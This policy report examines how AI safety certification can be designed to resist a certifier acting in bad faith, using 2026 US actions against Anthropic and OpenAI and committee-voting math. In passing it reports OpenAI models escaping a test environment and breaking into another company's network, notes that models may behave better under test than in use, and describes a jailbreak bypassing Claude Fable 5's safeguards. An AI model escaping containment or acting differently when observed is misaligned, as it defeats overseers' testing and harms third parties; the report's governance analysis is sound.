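# Designing AI safety certification that holds up when the certifier acts in bad faith

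## What can go wrong when the body that certifies AI safety acts in bad faith?

An AI safety certificate is a formal finding that an AI model, or the company that built it, meets a safety standard. A company may need one to release a model, to get legal protection if someone sues, or to sell to buyers who require it. Governments have long run similar processes for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The idea is recent for AI and mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. At the end of 2026, no US federal statute required a certificate, but members of Congress had proposed three measures that would let the government block a dangerous model.

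The certifier is whoever has the legal power to grant, refuse, delay or withdraw the safety finding. A certifier acts in bad faith when it uses that power for a purpose the law does not allow, such as punishing a company that has criticised the government. Careless testing and wrong guesses are not bad faith, however much damage they do. Competence is a separate problem, since a certifier with excellent tests can still ignore the results.

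### Who applies, who tests and who decides

Most proposals for AI borrow from drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the data to decide whether to allow it. A drug company tests a molecule on animals, then on people in a series of trials, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA follows the trials as they happen and can refuse approval at the end. Most of the cost comes from the experiments before the decision.

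In AI safety certification, the applicant is the developer. Testers assess what harm people could do with the model, such as breaking into computer networks or making a bioweapon, and how well its safeguards hold up. The testers may be government staff, which in the United States means the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body with a budget of about $15 million. They may also work for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to check developers.

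The official who makes the final decision is often separate from both the applicant and the tester. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, private verifiers would check developers, while the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. A new Under Secretary would run the system, and the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary could appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that every other Under Secretary in the department needs. Someone could act in bad faith at any of these points, but an official with the final say can override honest testers.

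### A licence, a certificate and a phone call

How much power the certifier has over a developer depends on what the developer loses by going without a certificate.

If a licence is required, a developer that is refused one cannot legally release its product. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up this kind of system, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under a voluntary scheme with legal protection, a developer may release without a certificate, but if it has one and is sued, it can cite the certificate in its defence. A developer that is refused therefore loses something like insurance. If the certifier approves a developer that doesn't deserve it, people injured by the product lose part of their claim.

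An intermediate design makes the test mandatory but gives the certifier no veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute criticized this kind of requirement as only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows.

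When the government informally asks a developer to limit a model's release, there is no application, published standard or written decision. President Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only.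 That seems right about the incentives, but OpenAI agreed to the request, and one case of compliance doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused.

Such soft arrangements have kept growing. In December 2026 a White House task force and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set dates for several safety measures. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs are to hire outside auditors by December 31. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, noted that the accord is nonbinding. Companies may like that, but it also means that a company under pressure has no decision to challenge.

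### Two harms and the tools that produce them

A certifier can block, delay or withdraw a safe model (wrongful refusal) or certify a dangerous one (wrongful approval). A dishonest certifier can do either with much the same methods.

| Tool | Against a critic | For a friend |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Reject a model that meets the standard | Certify a model that fails it |
| Delay | Ask for more tests until rivals catch up | Let the deadline pass, where silence counts as approval |
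| Criteria | Raise the bar after the developer has cleared it | Lower the bar, or accept the developer's own tests |
| Enforcement | Act on a flaw that other models share | Overlook the same flaw |
| Conditions | Threaten a penalty elsewhere unless the company changes the model | Waive a requirement, or attach conditions that nobody checks |

Outright rejection is probably the least attractive of these options to an official who wants to avoid a fight, because it produces a decision the company can contest. Threats leave less of a record. In an August 2026 letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked the administration what legal authority it relied on when it told a developer, "formally or informally", to modify a model under the prospect of an export control or another penalty. They also asked how it kept records of such demands.

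Officials can hide favours in the same way. The order lets the government help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. When the order was still a draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that this power, combined with a classified benchmark, would let officials favour some companies over others. They still thought the scheme's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart.

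A certifier can favour a company by approving its system on certain conditions and then never checking them. This is the hardest favour to spot because it looks identical to ordinary neglect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. Neglect could explain that figure without any bribery, so a certifier that deliberately went easy on a friend could pass it off as neglect too.

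### Telling bad faith from error

Suppose a certifier delays a model's release for sixty days, citing a real jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards). The delay might be retaliation, meaning official punishment for legally protected speech or conduct, because the developer sued the government in the spring. It might be political favouritism toward a rival with friends in office and a launch next month, or bribery, if the rival paid someone. Or the testers might have overestimated how much harm the jailbreak could do. The certifier's press release would give the same reason in every case. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, and an effective pretext is usually true but incomplete.

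An outsider therefore has to look past the stated reason and check whether other developers with the same flaw got the same treatment, whether the certifier skipped its normal steps, and whether the decision came soon after a quarrel. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, applies the first of these checks to the Anthropic case. He asks whether officials would have issued a similar order if they had received the same call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable.

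Capture fits this scheme badly because a captured regulator, one that has come to serve some or all of the firms it regulates, may have officials who sincerely believe that what suits the leading firms is good for safety. Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, that licensing favours incumbents such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can absorb compliance costs that a startup could not afford. Lyons adds that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons does not doubt that Altman's safety worries are genuine. Such sincerity makes capture difficult to police, because a rule against improper motives has no effect when everyone involved means well.

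### Why AI is a hard case

Frontier AI has few developers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that this makes approval regulation more workable, since a regulator can monitor all of them. It also makes singling one out easier, because a rule in neutral language can fit exactly one company. Bias is also harder to detect with so few cases. If an honest certifier holds up one model in five, more or less at random, and five developers each submit two models in a year, any particular developer has a 4 percent chance of having both held up, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the five is about 18 percent. Two holdups in a year are therefore very weak evidence that the certifier is targeting a company.

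The tests are also weak. Drug regulators know that a new molecule may damage the liver, and they have decades of statistics on how often and how badly. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe AI risk as closer to deep uncertainty, in which nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone give them probabilities. Testers tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined, and a model may behave better under test than in use. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, still found that the United States had no reliable way to measure frontier risk. Lyons concludes that certification gives at most a false sense of security. Weak tests also help a dishonest certifier, who can defend nearly any decision when experts disagree about what a test result means.

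Loose legal standards make abuse easier. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, defined adequate risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An honest official could apply that definition sensibly, but a dishonest one could pass or fail any model by adjusting the estimate of its benefits.

Some of the evidence is secret, often for good reasons. A public account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers, for example, so President Trump's order calls for a classified benchmark. But the administration reportedly finished the wider framework in August and then declined to publish it, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The five senators granted that the security concerns might be real, but asked for public criteria, notice, a chance to submit technical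 evidence, and some form of appeal.

A certifier can do serious damage just by delaying a decision. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the FDA. AI developers are more exposed to delay because they release models every few months and have no patent that holds rivals off for years. If a model stays ahead of its competitors for six months, a 30-day hold uses up a sixth of its best earning period, and a 90-day hold uses up half.

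Unlike drugs, AI models also produce speech. A certifier that controls release could ask for changes in how a model answers questions about a president, a war or an election, and call them safety measures. The Center for American Progress says secret demands of this kind are easy to imagine, and points to the administration's existing order against "woke AI", but it does not report that any have been made.

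### Would formal rules make abuse easier or harder?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects any power to approve models before release to lead to capture, politicised decisions and punishment for companies out of favour. It thinks the risk is greater with AI because AI produces expressive content. It cites the FDA as a precedent, saying the agency could impose extra reviews on drugs for clearly political motives. It sees the events of summer 2026 as confirmation and calls the voluntary scheme "a licensing system in disguise".

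The centre-left group Third Way draws the opposite lesson from the same summer. Sexton argues that the government already has a veto over AI releases, through export controls, and uses it according to who has a good relationship with whom. Clearance means something to the public only if it was based on the evidence. He therefore wants Congress to require a review of every frontier model, using the same process for all developers. Decisions to block a release would be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. He also worries that politicised decisions may let more dangerous models through.

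Cato and Third Way are closer than their slogans suggest. Cato calls the informal regime worse than formal licensing, because a statute would at least bring published reasons and a route of appeal. It also asks Congress for a law, though one confined to significant risks. Sexton concedes that giving release authority to the executive branch invites White House interference. They still disagree about how far written rules restrain an official who wants to get around them. Cato's FDA example counts against Third Way, since drug law is about as detailed as such law gets. But the export-control order came without any licensing statute, so the lack of a statute does not protect a company either. The events of 2026 support Third Way's account of the problem better than its proposed solution, because they show what officials can do without rules but not whether the same officials would have obeyed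 them.

Lyons would rely less on government and more on companies' own caution, backed by lawsuits, and notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring though no rule required it. Later events have weakened that argument. In July, according to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

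### Why a fix for one harm can worsen the other

The default rule sets what happens by law if the certifier misses its deadline. If the rule lets the model go ahead, a hostile certifier cannot block it by doing nothing, but a friendly one can let it through without signing anything. If the rule makes the model wait, a friendly certifier must sign an approval that someone may later have to explain, but a hostile one can block the model indefinitely by doing nothing.

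Other safeguards have the same problem. Requiring several agencies to agree makes a dangerous model more likely to be stopped, but it also gives an official with a grudge more places to block a safe one. The size of each effect depends on how many approvers there are and how many must say yes. Having private auditors judge the models distances the decision somewhat from the White House. However, the labs pay the auditors, and Sexton warns that badly designed ones could become rubber stamps. Legal protection for certified models gives developers a reason to seek testing, though it also makes every undeserved certificate more harmful.

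The two harms also differ in who notices them. A developer whose model the government has blocked knows at once, and has lawyers and a reason to complain. When a certifier approves a dangerous model, nobody has the same knowledge and motive to object, because the developer is content, its rivals may want the same leniency, and the people at risk do not know that they are. Complaints, lawsuits and press coverage will therefore tend to push even an honest certifier towards approval. Mistaken approvals can also be harder to undo. The government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after eighteen days, but no agency can recall a model once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

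## How did the US government restrict Anthropic in 2026, and was that bad faith?

The US government acted against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, twice in 2026. In February and March it cut the company off from federal work after a dispute over a military contract. In June it used export controls to force two new Anthropic models offline. The evidence of bad faith is strong in the contract dispute, largely because senior officials announced their reasons on social media. It is more mixed in the June shutdown, because some of the government's own experts took the officials' security concern seriously and most of the evidence was not made public.

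### The contract dispute

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the undisputed history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The department seemed content with these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

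That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The emails stayed polite as the public dispute intensified. Amodei published a long essay in January and gave the *New York Times* an interview in February, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

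On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. Hegseth said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, and take Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

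At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted a statement directing his department to make the designation and barring anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, agencies from the State Department to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began cutting off Claude. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower than Hegseth's post and kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems.

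This was a procurement exclusion, not a safety certificate. The government was deciding whom it would buy from, and trying to decide whom its contractors could buy from. Claude had not failed a test against any safety standard, and Anthropic could still release models to the public without anyone's permission. But a cabinet secretary had made a formal finding of risk under a security statute, much as a certifier would, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what the measures meant for them.

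### Motive in the contract dispute

Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance". Michael gave the official rationale in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after both men had announced the punishment. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In explaining why he thought the risk had grown, he complained that the company had used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", although bad press has no bearing on whether a supplier can sabotage a model.

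The memo's technical argument also failed. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the department has deployed it. By the summer, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Officials also behaved as though they did not believe the finding. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February 24 meeting and threatened to declare the company essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model.

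The government's lawyers argued that these talks showed it was not punishing speech, since officials who wanted to do that would have stopped negotiating. They also said the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause in silence. This has some support, since Hegseth tied his threat to the clause two days before Amodei's statement, and Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without any penalty. The judge thought the talks supported the opposite conclusion, because they suggested that officials would make a quiet deal after a public punishment, and in August ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation.

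Congress defined a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. If Hegseth made the designation to force a supplier to accept a contract term, he used the power for a purpose outside the statute. That would support the case for bad faith even if Amodei's essay played no part in his decision.

### The June order and the Fable shutdown

The White House issued its executive order on voluntary testing on June 2. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on May 21 because he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead in AI, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the May draft and the final order both ruled that out. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing scheme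 and a classified benchmark, so until about August 1 developers had no threshold to measure themselves against and no procedure to follow.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable went to the general public with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos went only to a small group of vetted partners doing defensive security work.

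Some officials had already lost patience with Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company promptly ended the firm's access when asked. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

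Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that someone could remove Fable's safeguards, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

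On June 12 officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence for any foreign national to use either model in any country, including the United States, and this applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

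### How the models came back

The two sides talked almost daily for two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was back the next day.

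In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's own testers, at CAISI, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its judgement is awkward for the officials who had pulled the model because of them.

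Anthropic agreed to do more than make a repair. Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement added early government access to its strongest models and their safeguards, plus staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this built on work Anthropic was already doing. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments are still undisclosed.

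### OpenAI's turn

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI began a preview on June 26 with around 20 government-approved organisations, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default but said it was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

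CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on July 9. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called this a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted," which would mean OpenAI had waited two weeks for a clearance that did not exist.

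### Alarm or payback?

Several facts favour the government in the June episode. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little to gain from a shutdown. The NSA looked at the problem before Lutnick acted. The GPT-5.6 request is the best evidence that officials were not simply singling out an enemy. The day after the shutdown, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the administration asked the same of OpenAI, whose chief executive had just sat beside Trump at the G7 summit.

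The government did treat OpenAI more gently. It sent OpenAI a request and gave it time to negotiate, while Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties and, by its own account, a few hours' notice. Part of the difference is innocent, because Fable was already publicly available and GPT-5.6 was not. OpenAI had also been showing its model to officials for weeks, but Anthropic says it had warned the government about Fable's release too.

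Anthropic's main argument is that the government punished it for something every rival does. It tested GPT-5.5 and other less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Officials answered that no other model reached the level that Mythos had set. Anthropic was judging the bypass by what it had actually produced, while the officials were judging it by the capabilities behind the safeguard. An honest official could worry that someone who had got one forbidden answer out of Fable would soon get the rest, even if the first was harmless.

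Whether the worry was reasonable depends on how far the bypass reached. Outside experts who took a public position mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls.

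The number of explanations is more troubling. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters account in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed the jailbreak and said Amodei had refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* traced the decision to a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave another reason, the company's attitude.

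All of these could be true at once, and the NSA's earlier push for controls suggests that the jailbreak was more the trigger for the order than the underlying reason. But if officials were mainly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, a better classifier on Fable did not address that concern. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that he had evaluated "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards in place, but he did not explain what the safeguards were.

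Officials' complaints about Anthropic's manners are the strongest evidence of an improper motive. One told Axios, "They screwed us" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might end the dispute, and Anthropic had apparently made things worse by enlisting a security expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". FOX Business reported that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the June 2 order. If officials imposed the controls because Anthropic didn't take the new scheme seriously enough, they used export law to enforce a scheme that is voluntary under the order's own terms. That would be bad faith even if nobody was still angry about the Pentagon contract.

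Both Sacks and an unnamed White House official denied any link to the Pentagon fight. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who wrote that he couldn't tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Most likely, officials were genuinely alarmed and already distrusted the company. Their distrust explains the speed and bluntness of the order better than it explains the decision to act at all. This is a guess about motive, and much of it rests on anonymous sources with a stake in how the story is told.

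### What an outsider could not check

The two sides disagree about basic events, and the documents that would settle the matter are not public.

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government clear Fable before release? | Anthropic failed to honour the new order | It gave notice several times and got explicit approval | Correspondence and test reports from before June 9 |
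| When did Anthropic hear of the problem? | Officials spent hours on the phone with it from early Friday | A call came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline and no details | Call records |
| Did Amodei refuse to act? | Sacks says yes | It never refused to fix anything | Notes of the calls |
| How much did the bypass unlock? | The guardrails could come off | Only minor findings that weaker models can match | Amazon's report and the NSA's review |

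The officials' accounts differ slightly on whether Amodei refused. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), citing a senior White House official, reports that Amodei asked for more time and information during the calls but would not promise to pull the model. Sacks may have heard that as a refusal, but a careful executive might also respond that way to a threat nobody had described to him.

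Even with better records, there would have been no agreed standard to judge the decision against. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who had done the technical evaluation, whether the department had judged every model by the same test, what would get the controls lifted, and who would decide. Anthropic conceded that no agreed scale existed for how serious a jailbreak is. It has since proposed one that scores how much new capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. No such scale existed on June 12, so nobody could show whether Lutnick had applied the right standard. The same problem applies to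 GPT-5.6, because outsiders can't tell what CAISI needed to see before the administration relented.

The contract dispute was easier to judge than the June dispute because Congress had defined supply chain risk and because Anthropic sued. The lawsuit forced the government to hand over its file, which contained four pages of reasons. The June dispute ended in a negotiated deal, and officials never had to hand over their file on it.

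## How should approvals be combined when any one approver might be dishonest?

In June 2026, a single letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was enough to take Anthropic's newest models offline. Congress could make that harder by requiring several approvers, but the protection depends on who they are and how many must agree. Three agencies that obey the same president protect little better than one. In the simplest mathematical model, a majority vote among approvers who answer to different people is the best guard against both wrongful refusal and wrongful approval.

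### All must approve, or any may

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz began the formal study of this problem in 1986 by comparing two ways of organising a decision. In a hierarchy, every unit must approve a project for it to go ahead, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) illustrates the difference with two people who each have a 50 percent chance of approving a project. The chance that it goes ahead is 25 percent if both must approve and 75 percent if either may. Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

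Most real committees fall somewhere in between. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied groups of n members that accept a project when at least k of them approve. This is a sign-off rule, such as two of three. If each member independently approves with probability p, the group approves with probability

$$h(k,n,p)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

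Here j is the number of members who approve. The term in brackets counts the possible sets of j approving members, and the sum adds the probabilities of every outcome with k or more approvals. To judge a rule, one runs the formula twice, once with the chance that a member approves a safe model and once with the chance that a member approves a dangerous one.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that committee members are honest, want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Applying the formula to bad faith means treating dishonesty as another source of wrong answers, which works as long as one member's dishonesty doesn't make another's more likely.

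### A worked example

Suppose each approver has a 20 percent chance of acting in bad faith in any given case. These numbers are invented, and they assume the worst about motive: a dishonest approver always refuses a safe model and always approves a dangerous one. (In practice an official with a grudge would sometimes refuse a model that really was dangerous, and do no harm.) An honest approver still makes a mistake 5 percent of the time. A single certifier is then wrong with probability

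$$0.20+0.80\times0.05=0.24$$

If two approvers must both agree, a safe model is approved only when both are right, which happens 0.76 × 0.76 = 57.8 percent of the time, so it is wrongly refused 42.2 percent of the time. A dangerous model is approved only when both are wrong, which happens 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8 percent of the time. If approval from either one is enough, the two error rates swap. Under both rules, adding the second approver makes one error much rarer and the other much more common than the 24 percent rate with a single approver.

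With three approvers and a two-of-three rule, the group goes wrong only if exactly two members are wrong or all three are:

$$3\times0.24^2\times0.76+0.24^3=0.145$$

The chance of either harm falls to 14.5 percent, because a lone dishonest approver can neither block a safe model nor push a dangerous one through. Adding approvers lowers it further, to 9.3 percent when three of five must agree and 6.2 percent when four of seven must.

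### When the approvers share a master

All of this assumes that each approver turns dishonest separately. Suppose instead that one official controls all three, and that when this official acts in bad faith, which still happens 20 percent of the time, all three do. In those cases the vote is always wrong. In the other 80 percent, two of the three must make an honest mistake in the same case:

$$0.20+0.80\times(3\times0.05^2\times0.95+0.05^3)=0.206$$

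The result, 20.6 percent, is barely better than the 24 percent for a single certifier, and the whole improvement comes from catching honest mistakes.

| Sign-off rule | Separate masters: wrongful refusal | Separate masters: wrongful approval | One master: wrongful refusal | One master: wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Both of two | 42.2% | 5.8% | 27.8% | 20.2% |
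| Two of three | 14.5% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| All of three | 56.1% | 1.4% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| Three of five | 9.3% | 9.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% |

When the same party controls all the approvers, no sign-off rule reduces either harm below 20 percent. Three independent approvers do better than any number of approvers controlled by the same party.

Adding one outsider to a controlled group may not help. If one party controls two of the three approvers and the third is independent, a two-of-three rule goes wrong 22.0 percent of the time. The pair can outvote the outsider, whose vote matters only when the pair disagree and who may also be dishonest. Under a k-of-n rule, someone who controls m approvers can force an approval if m is at least k, and can block one if m is at least n − k + 1. Nobody should therefore control more than one approver under a two-of-three rule, or more than two under a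 three-of-five rule.

Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, argue that economists should treat government as many bodies, each with its own constituency, rather than as a single actor. How well this description fits varies between governments, and within one government over time. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic, they began complying within days, so on that question they acted as one approver. Licensing systems that require several agencies to agree, such as export control, have the same weakness whenever the agencies report to one president. Private auditors may avoid this weakness, depending on who pays and licenses them.

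### Shared mistakes and suspicious agreement

Approvers can fail together without any dishonesty. If three agencies all rely on one test report, a flaw in the report misleads all three. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this effect by having 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items whose correctness was known, such as computer programs and solutions to maths problems. Different models' errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the models share all their errors. When the researchers asked the same model several times, its answers were so alike that a majority of three was hardly better than a single answer.

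They also derived a limit on what more voters can achieve. If each voter is right with probability p, above one half, and errors have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the committee grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14 percent. A thousand voters can't do better than that. Government agencies are not language models, so the measured correlations don't carry over to them, but the limit applies to any voters whose errors share a common cause in this way.

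Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence of quality than one would expect, because everyone may have failed together. In the worked example with one master, a 3–0 vote for approval is about 3.4 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. A 2–1 vote is 19 times as likely, because a split shows that nobody dictated the result. An outsider shouldn't rely too heavily on a split vote, though, because a master who understood this could order one subordinate to dissent.

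### Splitting regulators to make collusion harder

So far the chance of bad faith has been fixed, but it may depend on how a government divides the work. Laffont and Martimort (1999) found that splitting regulatory tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture (*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*). Laffont (2000) explains the mechanism in *Multiregulation and Development*, using a related model he developed with Mathieu Meleu.

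In that model a government pays a monopoly to produce something, and only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high. A firm with low costs can pretend they are high and keep the difference. A regulator sometimes finds proof of the low costs and can either report it or hide it in return for a bribe, so the government's reward for reporting has to be at least as attractive as the bribe.

Suppose there are two independent ways of looking for the proof, each of which succeeds half the time, and a bribe to hide it would be worth 100 to a regulator. If one regulator uses both methods, it finds proof 75 percent of the time and needs a reward of 100 each time, for an average cost of 75. If each method is given to a different regulator, one who finds proof knows there is a 50 percent chance that the other has found it too, in which case hiding it is pointless and the firm won't pay. Taking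 the bribe is then worth only 50 on average, so a reward worth 50 on average is enough. Each regulator finds proof half the time, so the average cost for the two together is 50.

The equivalent in AI certification would be a test showing that a model can help someone build a weapon. A developer has less reason to offer a tester a favour for hiding the result if another tester may report it anyway.

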